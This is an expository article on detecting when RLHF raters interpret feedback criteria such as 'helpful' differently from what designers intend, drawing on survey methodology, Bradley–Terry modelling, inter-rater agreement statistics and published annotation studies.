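# Detecting when human raters interpret feedback instructions differently than designers intend

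## How raters' judgments become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or good tone, which they can recognise in an answer but cannot write down as a formula. They give written instructions to raters (often called annotators or labelers in research papers), who compare or score the outputs. The model then learns from the raters' judgments.

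The instructions name a criterion, which is the quality raters should judge. Interpretive divergence occurs when raters apply a different meaning of the criterion from the one designers had in mind, called the intended reading. It is hard to detect afterwards because the data record only which response a rater picked, not how the rater understood the criterion.

Reading the instructions differently is a fault if the company hired raters to apply its own standard. A company that wants to learn what the public values might welcome disagreement about the meaning of "helpful", but it would still need to know which meaning each rater had in mind.

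### From written instructions to a trained model

A rater compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, producing a preference pair, the basic unit of the data. One reason to use comparisons, Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. In some interfaces, raters also indicate how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this, but the company, like other developers, reduced each rating to a win or loss before training on it.

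OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, illustrates the full process. According to *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a university lecture, OpenAI screened about 40 contractors, who first wrote ideal responses to prompts for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 preference pairs. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response raters would favour. Finally, the language model produced new responses, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the language model towards higher scores.

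In that last stage, the reward model alone applies the standard it learned from the ratings to responses that no rater saw. If raters tend to prefer longer or more polite answers, the reward model will give those answers higher scores.

Many developers buy their ratings from specialist firms. The buyer and vendor first agree on the instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents with corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Buyers use the first weeks for calibration and expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. A team loses little if it discovers a misreading before the first batch, but by week five it has already collected most of its data under the wrong meaning.

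### One score for every rater

To turn choices into scores, reward models commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r, and it ties the scores to the raters' choices by this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

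The formula has no term for the rater. It gives each response a single score that applies to everyone, so when two raters choose differently, it treats their disagreement as chance and as evidence that the responses are close in quality. *Lecture 8*, from the website of Lambert's book, points out that this single score also has to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) notes that every RLHF algorithm assumes some model of how people form preferences, and that a poor model risks a poor estimate of what people want.

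In a hypothetical example, a team tells its raters to choose the more helpful response. The designers mean "solves the user's problem", and 70% of the raters understand it that way. The other 30% read "helpful" as "gives the most information". The two readings lead to different choices in 15% of ordinary pairs, so the second group goes against the designers' meaning in 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of all choices.

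The difference is small overall, but it falls entirely on the pairs that could teach the model to distinguish solving a problem from supplying information. If every rater follows their own reading of the instructions, the problem-solving response wins 70% of the choices on such a pair. The formula converts that split into a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 95% of raters had chosen the problem-solving response, the lead would have been about 2.9. The reward model still ranks the right response first, but another appealing feature, such as a friendlier tone, could outweigh so small a lead. The model would assign the same 0.85 if all the raters understood the instructions as the designers intended but found the pair a close call.

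ElFadeel, in a personal essay on the Bradley–Terry model, describes a starker case in which half the raters like detailed technical answers, half like short accessible ones, and the model ends up with a middling answer that neither half wants. The essay cites a proof by Shen and colleagues (2025) that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when the preferences come from a mixture of distinct groups. The proof concerns people who want different things, but the same arithmetic applies when people want the same thing and read the instruction differently.

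The raters in the invented example have a split reading, since some understand the instruction as intended and others do not. If they had a shared misreading, with nearly all of them looking for the most information, the more informative response would lead instead, and the reward model would learn to prefer it with high confidence.

### Where the meaning of an instruction enters

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps, following a scheme developed by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau and colleagues. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) introduced this scheme to AI developers in a position paper, *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*. To see how the steps apply to rating, suppose a rater must choose the more helpful of two responses to a user who pasted in a spreadsheet formula that returns an error. Response A points out a missing bracket and supplies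 the corrected formula. Response B explains at length what each type of spreadsheet error means but doesn't fix the formula.

1. Comprehension: the rater works out what "more helpful" is asking for.
2. Retrieval: the rater calls to mind what bears on the question, such as the contents of both responses and some knowledge of spreadsheets.
3. Integration: the rater weighs this material and forms a judgment.
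4. Mapping: the rater fits the judgment to the choices on the screen, here A or B.

A rater who understands "helpful" as "solves the user's problem" picks response A, while one who understands it as "gives the most information" picks B. The raters differ at the comprehension step, and both may carry out the other three steps correctly. Asking the second rater to take more care would not help, because searching more carefully for the most informative response would make them more likely to pick B.

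A rater's choice alone does not show which step went wrong. A rater who reads the instruction as intended but fails to notice that A repairs the formula will also pick B. That is a failure of retrieval, and it needs a different remedy than a misread instruction does. People also do not always take the steps in order. Eckman and colleagues point out that the answer options can lead a person to go back and reinterpret the question.

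Raters may be especially likely to interpret a familiar word like "helpful" differently than designers intend. Studies cited by Eckman and colleagues found that survey respondents tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they believe they already know the concept. Paid raters may not behave the same way.

Even a close reading of the instructions does not always show which interpretation the designers intended. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on training models that handle images as well as text, published its scoring guide for helpfulness. Under the guide, raters base the score on how effectively the response "solves the problem or provides relevant insights". They also consider completeness, and give the lowest score to responses that lack depth and detail. A diligent rater could interpret this guide in either of the two ways described in the spreadsheet case.

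### Rating as a kind of survey

Eckman and colleagues argue that developers should collect labels much as survey researchers collect answers. In both tasks, a person sees a prompt and a closed set of choices on a screen. Both also require answers that capture the person's judgment and a group of people who represent the relevant population. Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. They note that behavioural scientists have documented for sixty years that people interpret identical questions differently and often construct a preference on the spot.

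Eckman and colleagues concede that labeling differs from answering a survey in several ways. Survey respondents answer many different questions and finish when the questions run out, whereas labelers judge similar items repeatedly and often decide when to stop. Surveys usually ask people about themselves, while labeling more often concerns something else, such as a photograph, although RLHF frequently asks for personal opinions. Researchers might use a survey to estimate what proportion of US adults lack health insurance, whereas developers use labels to train models on patterns that they can apply to new cases.

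Comprehension matters, if anything, more in rating than in surveys. A respondent who misunderstands one survey question gives one unreliable answer among many, but a rater who misunderstands "helpful" repeats the mistake on every pair where the intended and mistaken meanings favor different responses. Because each rater makes many choices, though, a consistent misreading might show up in them.

There is some direct evidence that lessons from surveys carry over to labeling. Kern and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to one of five screen layouts for marking tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Across the layouts, the share of offensive-language labels ranged from 52% to 59% and the share of hate-speech labels from 27% to 34%. Models trained on the different sets of labels differed in accuracy by two or three percentage points. These figures come from *Human-Centered Data Collection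 for Machine Learning*, a set of course slides by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026). The experiment shows that task design changes the labels, but Kern and colleagues did not ask people what they took "offensive" to mean, and they did not use preference pairs.

Survey organisations often spend weeks or months testing their questions before use. They hold cognitive interviews, which are one-to-one conversations about how a person understood a question and arrived at an answer, and then try the survey on a small group. Eckman and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such testing "could improve the instructions and prompts given to labelers", but cited no trial of it on labelers. They also knew of no research on plain wording or reading level in labeling instructions.

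Two years later, the 2026 slides still list pretesting protocols among the things that surveys have and machine learning lacks. According to the slides, labelers commonly receive a PDF of instructions with no feedback or questions, begin production work at once, and face quality checks only after the data are in. The slides recommend instead that labelers flag ambiguities early and pass a test on items with known answers before they start, and that the instructions evolve over time. This account rests on the judgment of experienced practitioners (Gordon works at Prolific, a company that recruits online participants), and the slides don't count how many teams work in either way.

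### What developers disclose

Outsiders can learn little about how the leading developers instruct their raters. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) review public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from one company, OpenAI, from 2017 onward. They treat RLHF as part survey and part content moderation, because the instructions that define "good" behaviour for raters also determine what the finished system may do. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards, notably on construct validity (whether a measure captures the quality it claims to measure). They also judge the disclosures insufficient for a meaningful evaluation from the standpoint of differing values.

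Recent documents from several companies fit that picture:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that workers on outside platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its passage on these workers covers fair pay and safe workplaces, and does not mention their instructions.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has a short section on data and training with no mention of raters. The matching section for the earlier GPT-5.6 had listed information from "human trainers and researchers", as OpenAI then put it. The change in wording does not show that the company stopped using raters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, adds that vendors and experienced professionals create some of the data.
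- Google (2026), in a July summary of Gemini's training content, lists "human-preference data" among the post-training material, in the same words as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.
- SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals".

None of these passages describes a test of what raters understood. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades developers on openness, asked them how they acquire their data and gave human preference annotation as one example. Google scored 0 on this question in the center's *Google Transparency Report*, as did Grok's developer in the *xAI Transparency Report*.

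The lack of published checks is weak evidence that companies don't check how raters read their instructions. The calibration weeks that Lambert describes give buyers a chance to notice and correct misreadings, and some teams may well interview their raters without reporting it. Some earlier papers also disclosed more. Eckman and colleagues commend several from 2020 to 2022, including InstructGPT's, for documenting how they collected labels. But as of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the collection methods.

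### Where human ratings still matter in 2026

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources of reward now used alongside human feedback. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have an AI judge assess a response on each criterion and combine the results into one score. This extends automatic scoring to tasks without a right answer, but the score depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

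Human choices remain useful where quality is a matter of taste or judgment. Google Cloud offers customers training on preference pairs to capture subjective preferences that are hard to define with labels, as described in *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to RLHF skip collecting human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

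The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, takes its prompts from an older human preference dataset but ignores that dataset's human choices during training. An existing open reward model does all the scoring. A team that works this way has no raters of its own who could misread instructions, but it inherits whatever interpretation of "better" the reward model was trained on.

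Human judgments can also be used indirectly, to train an AI judge. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both a model that writes rubrics and a judge that scores responses by them, and rewards both for reproducing the order that people chose. If one rater from the invented example labeled each pair, the judge would be rewarded for ranking the more informative response first on three in ten of the pairs where the readings favor different responses.

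## How one instruction comes to be read in several ways

A rater's reading of a criterion diverges from the designers' when the rater has a definite but unintended idea of what the criterion means. The rater may apply that idea with complete consistency, and it changes the outcome only on pairs where the two meanings favour different responses. In the invented example, some raters misread the criterion, and 4.5% of all choices go against the designers' meaning as a result. If all the raters shared the misreading, that figure would rise to about 15%, and they would agree with one another while making the mistake.

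### Four raters who pick the wrong response

Return to the user with the broken spreadsheet formula. Response A supplies the missing bracket, while response B explains every type of spreadsheet error and fixes nothing. The designers want raters to pick A, but four raters pick B:

- Ana reads both responses closely. She takes "more helpful" to mean "more informative", so she picks B.
- Ben is in a hurry. He clicks on B without reading either response to the end.
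- Chloe has never used a spreadsheet and has no view on which response is better. The screen requires an answer, so she guesses.
- Dev knows that the designers want the response that solves the problem. He believes that an assistant should teach people to repair their own formulas, and he picks B for that reason.

Only Ana has misread the instruction, but the dataset holds the same entry for all four raters. If a designer explained the intended reading, Ana would switch to A, here and on similar pairs. Ben would have to slow down before the explanation could help, and Dev would learn nothing new from it. Chloe would still be guessing. Survey researchers call an answer like hers a non-attitude, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply that category to RLHF.

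It can be hard to tell whether a rater has misunderstood an instruction or disagrees with the designers' values. Someone who cares about teaching may insist that "helpful" means teaching, and then a dispute about the word is also a dispute about values. A workable test is whether raters would adopt the designers' meaning once they heard it.

### Where a misreading fits among annotation problems

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) sorts annotation problems by their source, drawing on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The table applies the paper's five sources to the spreadsheet pair.

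| Source | Definition | How it could produce a vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | Ben clicks without reading |
| Ambiguity | The instructions contain too little information to settle the label | Nobody defined "helpful", so Ana supplies a meaning |
| Impossibility | The item itself contains too little information | The formula is cut off, so nobody can tell whether A's repair works |
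| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs or opinions | Dev values teaching over fixing |
| Identity | The rater does not belong to the population the team wanted | The team wanted beginners' views and hired accountants |

The table has no separate row for misreadings, because how a misreading is classified depends on what the designers wrote. Ana's vote is a case of ambiguity if they wrote only "choose the more helpful response", but it is an error if they defined "helpful" and she skipped the definition, even if she was careful afterwards.

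Ambiguity and rater error need different remedies. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for ambiguity, and retraining raters, giving them feedback or removing them for error. If a team removes Ana over an ambiguous instruction, her replacement will have to interpret the same vague word. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers often treated all labels with low agreement as rater errors, and so refused to pay for large amounts of work.

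All ten interviewees held research roles, and nine had managed annotation projects. Professional raters might draw up a different list.

### Why raters arrive at different meanings

Vague words are the most obvious cause, and a short definition may do little to help. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and its members agreed with each other 73.9% of the time on average. Another group used a short definition to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 72.5% of the time. The third group had detailed guidelines as well as the definition, and agreed 93.7% of the time.

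The people given the short definition also tended to disagree over the same posts as the people who went by personal feeling, from which Röttger and colleagues infer that the short-definition group fell back on their own views. High agreement in the remaining group does not prove that its members understood the guidelines as intended, and the experiment used single posts rather than preference pairs. Still, the experiment suggests that adding "by helpful we mean useful to the user" to an instruction would not achieve much.

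Raters can also understand every criterion but disagree about which matters most, because designers who leave the ranking open leave raters to set their own. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four summaries. Often all four had defects, so labelers had to trade one quality against another, which the researchers themselves found hard to do consistently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave labelers six qualities in rough order of weight, from capturing the essence of a post down to matching its style. They warned that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading these off, and that labelers would learn how through practice and feedback. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers had three main criteria and a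 fourth that they were to weigh as they saw fit.

Examples can mislead too, if raters take them for the whole rule. If the better response in every training example happens to be the longer one, a sensible rater could conclude that length is what counts. Ziegler and colleagues relied heavily on examples. They gave the data company Scale AI about 100 comparisons of their own, and note that the written instructions "do not completely define the task". Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers. It then collected items that several of them agreed on, mixed these into the work of a larger group of freelancers, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. This system could spread any quirk in how the trusted labelers understood the task to the freelancers who remained.

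Detailed guidelines help only if people read them. Eckman and colleagues reported that survey respondents often skip definitions of concepts they think they know, and rating guidelines can be far longer than a survey definition. Röttger and colleagues mention leaked guidelines for Facebook moderators that ran to 300 pages. They point out that raters need to go back to the guidelines while they work, which requires enough time per item and a well-designed screen.

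Many raters may not have that time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union-CWA and TechEquity, 2025) surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some said they were not paid for time beyond the estimate.

Only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, while 36% called it ineffective. Nearly half (46%) said they received tasks without adequate training at least several times a week, and another 37% said this happened at least once a month. One fact checker described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. Rapid revision can also lead raters to interpret the same task differently, if some work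 from the old version and others from the new.

The respondents came through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. They included content moderators and search raters as well as people who compare AI responses. AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not test how respondents understood any criterion, so their figures describe conditions in which misreadings could easily arise, but not how often they occur.

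Finally, people may apply a different standard when they hear a response than when they read it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) assigned participants to rate responses either as text or as synthetic speech. The study used 100 prompts with two responses each, and about nine people rated each response in each form. Listeners and readers favoured the same response on only 53 prompts, which is close to what chance would produce.

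In their written reasons, listeners also used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers more often used "detail" and "response". This resembles the invented example, in that listeners leaned towards solving the user's problem and readers towards giving information. But Broukhim and colleagues asked for ratings from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and described no more specific criterion, so there was no intended reading to depart from. Some of the 47 mismatches will also be noise, since averages over nine raters are imperfect. Noise is unlikely to explain all of them, because a statistical model that let the effect of speech vary from prompt to prompt fit the ratings significantly better. A team that collects ratings in both forms should not assume that "better" means the same thing in each. The wording and layout of a rating screen can also shift labels, and Kern and colleagues showed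 this for layout in an experiment with tweets.

### How often people misread survey questions

Survey researchers have studied misreading directly for decades. In a well-known study that the British researcher William Belson published in 1981, interviewers asked people test questions as in an ordinary survey, and a second interview then established how each person had understood them. Many people had understood everyday words in ways the question writers did not intend.

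Another approach is to check whether people's answers change once they know the official meaning. Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad used a version of this approach in 2000 for questions about smoking. According to *Promoting uniform question understanding in today's and tomorrow's surveys*, they compared people's answers in an interview with the same people's answers on a self-administered questionnaire.

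Schober and colleagues (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, analysed 131 interviews about tobacco use. They asked respondents how they had interpreted expressions such as "smoking" and "every day", then gave them the questionnaire again with standard definitions. Interpretations varied widely, and 12% of respondents changed their answer about whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their entire life. Some of that change could come from second thoughts rather than the definition, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice.

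In other cases, respondents used an unintended meaning but gave the same answer as they would have under the official one. For example, a heavy smoker has smoked 100 cigarettes however they count shared ones. Similarly, in the invented example, raters would choose the same response under either reading on 85% of pairs.

Clarification does not reliably solve the problem. In the smoking interviews, some attempts to explain a term failed and some seemed to make understanding worse. Laboratory results were more encouraging. In *Misunderstanding standardized language in research interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) found that respondents interpreted terms like "household furniture" quite differently than intended when interviewers left the meaning up to them. They understood the terms better when interviewers explained them on request, and best when interviewers also stepped in whenever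 they suspected confusion, which nobody can do for raters who work alone from a PDF.

None of these results shows how often people who rate AI outputs read the same instruction differently. The survey respondents were answering factual questions about their own lives, and "helpful" is arguably vaguer than "smoking" or "furniture".

### A documented case at OpenAI

OpenAI's early work on summaries is a rare published example of researchers discovering that labelers applied a different standard from theirs. Ziegler and colleagues trained language models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told labelers that a good summary is useful, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the original. Their main models learned from 60,000 labels for each type of text.

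The summarization models trained by Ziegler and colleagues mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The researchers saw a mismatch between the idea of quality they had meant to teach the model and the one labelers used to judge summaries.

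They suggested two reasons. First, copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and they had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Second, checking for copying is fast, so labelers who mainly did that could get through more work. The same choices could therefore come from a shared misreading like Ana's, if labelers believed that accuracy was nearly all that mattered, or from something closer to Ben's case, if they used copying as a shortcut.

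The labels contained some warning signs. When two of the researchers picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeler agreed much less often, 46% of the time according to the main text and 38% according to the appendix. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues measured this agreement only after collecting the data. They collected labels continuously during training, which made quality control difficult, and they didn't catch the problem in time.

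The next project, by Stiennon and colleagues, included several of the same researchers. They cited the mismatch and changed their procedure:

1. They compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few labelers, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group.
2. New labelers went through paid training. On some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
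3. The researchers kept only labelers who reached a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with them.
4. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, and answered questions in a shared chat room, in office hours and sometimes in individual video calls.
5. In most batches they repeated one type of comparison, to see whether labelers' standards were drifting over time. They saw little sign of it.

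On a subset of pairs, labelers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures cannot be compared with those from 2019, because a random pick between two summaries already matches half the time. They also don't show which change helped. The researchers dismissed labelers who disagreed with them too often, which would raise agreement even if the training taught nobody anything.

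Stiennon and colleagues also cast some doubt on the original diagnosis. Despite all this training, their labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking by hand. Some of the apparent labeler mistakes in 2019 may have been fair judgments of poor reference summaries.

### When a different reading is an error

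Calling Ana's choice a mistake assumes that the designers decide what "helpful" means. She could reply that they have no special authority over the meaning of an ordinary English word, and that many users of the finished system may understand it as she does. Whether she is right depends on what the designers hired her to do.

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two purposes of annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a single belief set out in the guidelines, as when a social media company needs labels that follow its content policy. Disagreement then means raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and a researcher may want to record how they differ. Röttger and colleagues argue that most language datasets were built without a choice between the two. Such data neither represent the range of opinion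 properly nor follow one standard consistently.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that raters can have. Each gives Ana's vote a different standing:

- Extension: raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. Ana's reading is an error and the designers can overrule it. Coyne puts InstructGPT here, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", along with the two summary projects.
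- Evidence: raters tell designers something that the designers do not already know. If the question is which response solves the problem, Ana's vote is no evidence, because she answered a different question. If the designers want to learn what the public regards as helpful, her reading is a finding.
- Authority: raters help decide how the system should behave, as a "mini-legislature" that represents the population. Designers who have accepted this arrangement cannot discard Ana's vote merely because they dislike her reading.

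Coyne lists Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants as evidence. The researchers chose not to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit", so by that standard Ana did nothing wrong.

The objection therefore holds only for some projects, and her reading matters even in those. Even where raters have authority, their votes are hard to act on if they understood the question in two different ways. Röttger and colleagues note that in descriptive work it is difficult to tell a real difference of belief from a rater's error.

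Raters often cannot tell which role they have. Coyne quotes an InstructGPT instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater might apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards, and the resulting data would mix all three. Coyne calls this fragmentation and thinks it may partly explain why raters so often disagree. No measurement supports that conjecture, but a rater who understands the word "helpful" can still misread the instruction by applying the wrong party's idea of helpfulness.

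Designers can better defend their intended meaning when they have written it down. Röttger and colleagues count this as an advantage of prescriptive guidelines, because outsiders can then examine and challenge the chosen belief. It is also fairer to raters, who can hardly be blamed for missing a standard that the designers never wrote down.

Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing the raters' role separately for each. For the spreadsheet pair, designers could insist on their own standard for whether a response fixes the formula, and let a representative group of people decide how much explanation the response should include.

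## Why agreement and consistency checks can miss a misreading

Teams that collect ratings usually check them by having several raters judge the same items and counting how often the raters agree. Seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed did this. A misreading can easily pass this check, whether all the raters share it or only some do.

### Agreement between raters

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects it for matches that arise by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

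κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters systematically disagree.

The correction matters most when nearly all answers fall into one category. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0, because two people who accept almost everything would match that often by chance. Preference pairs rarely cause this problem if the software shuffles which response appears first, because each rater then picks A about half the time and Pe is close to 0.5.

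Suppose every rater in the invented example applies either the intended reading (70% of them) or the unintended one (30%) without error. Two raters drawn at random hold different readings with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and two such raters disagree on 15% of pairs. Agreement is therefore 1 − 0.42 × 0.15 = 93.7%, and kappa is (0.937 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.87. On a widely used scale from 1977, anything above 0.8 counts as "almost perfect", although James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

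The table compares this split reading with two other cases, one in which everyone understands the instruction and one in which everyone misreads it.

| | All read as intended | 30% misread | All misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 100% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Test-retest consistency | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels, one rater per pair | 0% | 4.5% | 15% |
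| Wrong labels, majority of three | 0% | 3.2% | 15% |

Agreement and consistency are identical in the first and last columns, so neither can reveal a misreading that all raters share. Agreement also doesn't track the share of wrong labels, which keeps rising as the misreading spreads from 30% of raters to all of them. Over the same range, agreement falls to 92.5% when the raters are evenly divided and then rises to 100%.

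Taking the majority of three judgments per pair helps only a little. The majority label follows the unintended reading on a conflicting pair whenever at least two of the three raters hold that reading, which happens 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of the time. That comes to 3.2% of all pairs, so the team has tripled its costs to remove fewer than a third of the wrong labels. If 60% of raters held the unintended reading, voting would make the labels worse, because that reading would decide 64.8% of the conflicting pairs instead of 60%.

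### Agreement in real preference data

Real raters make mistakes, and a team would have good reason to be pleased with 93.7% agreement, which is higher than the rates reported in two recent papers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.43. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on its own preference pairs and gives 60% to 75% as the usual range in earlier work.

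A low agreement figure does not show that raters misread the instructions either. James lists vague instructions, poor training and the subjectivity of the task among the possible causes. In the study of research reports, kappa ranged from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts. The experts may have found the arts reports harder to tell apart, or they may have had different ideas of what makes one good, and kappa cannot distinguish between these explanations.

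High agreement can also have bad causes. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments, which may inflate agreement. For example, if hurried raters all pick the longer response, they will agree. Teams can also raise agreement by changing the task so that it captures less of what they wanted to measure. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team switched from coding sentences to coding longer passages to improve agreement. A remark that a lawyer made three times would then count only once, but the interviewee thought the repetition mattered. Several interviewees knew that raters can agree and still be wrong, but felt they needed high agreement for others to accept their data.

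### Asking the same rater twice

To check test-retest consistency, a team shows a rater the same pair again, preferably after a delay and with the responses in the opposite order. This works well against some of the raters who picked the wrong response to the broken spreadsheet formula. Chloe, who guessed, would contradict herself about half the time, and Ben, who clicked without reading, might well contradict himself too. But Ana, who thinks "helpful" means "informative", would pick the long explanation again.

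Few researchers check whether a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees responded to the idea by asking, "Like, check over your own work?" Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported the check, or less than 0.07%, though they acknowledge that many of the others had no reason to report it. More than half of the 56 concerned machine translation. Fifteen gave too little information to establish how long raters had waited before repeating an item, and most of the rest repeated items within a single session, when a rater may simply remember the first answer.

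Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 200 items twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks such as spotting offensive language. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers had chosen items that earlier annotators disagreed about, so ordinary items would probably give higher figures.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rare measurement of how consistently people judge AI preference pairs. Ten people compared pairs of responses to their own past queries, then judged 75 of the comparisons again three days later. They favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", although a gap of that size could arise by chance in a sample this small. The researchers then built their model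 from the "much better" judgments alone. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it would not remove a misreading, because a rater who values information may find the longer explanation much better both times.

This much noise can also hide a split in how raters read the instruction. Suppose the raters in the invented example depart from their own reading at random on one choice in five. Each rater then repeats a choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in the three-day experiment. If everyone held the intended reading, two raters would also agree 68% of the time. With the 70–30 split, they would agree 65.7% of the time. A team that saw only the agreement figure could not attribute the two-point drop to a misreading, because raters who all understood the instruction but slipped on 22% of choices would agree at the same rate.

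Comparing the two statistics works better in principle, because raters who match themselves more often than they match one another differ in some systematic way. But in this example, a team would need roughly 3,300 repeated pairs and 3,300 shared pairs to distinguish a two-point gap from chance. Even then, it would know only that its raters differ, not whether they differ over the meaning of "helpful", values or something else.

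Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a scheme for interpreting agreement between raters together with each rater's own consistency. When raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another, the scheme attributes the disagreement to differing perspectives. When they are consistent and also agree, it classes the items as straightforward and the data as good quality. A large split in how raters read the instructions would therefore be taken for a difference of opinion, and a misreading they all shared would be taken for good data. The scheme also failed its first test, in which two researchers sorted the items into straightforward, subjective and ambiguous ones. Their categories showed no significant relation to the agreement or consistency figures, and the two researchers often disagreed with each other.

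### Unstable preferences and steady misreadings

Ghafouri and colleagues make a detailed case for consistency checks in RLHF, and they also state plainly what such checks cannot do. They divide raters' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer like Chloe's guess. Teams should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may differ on another day. It carries a weak signal, and teams should improve the way they ask.
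- A measurement artifact reflects a fault in the measurement, such as a rater's confusion about the task. Teams should repair the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's real values or tastes, and is suitable for training.

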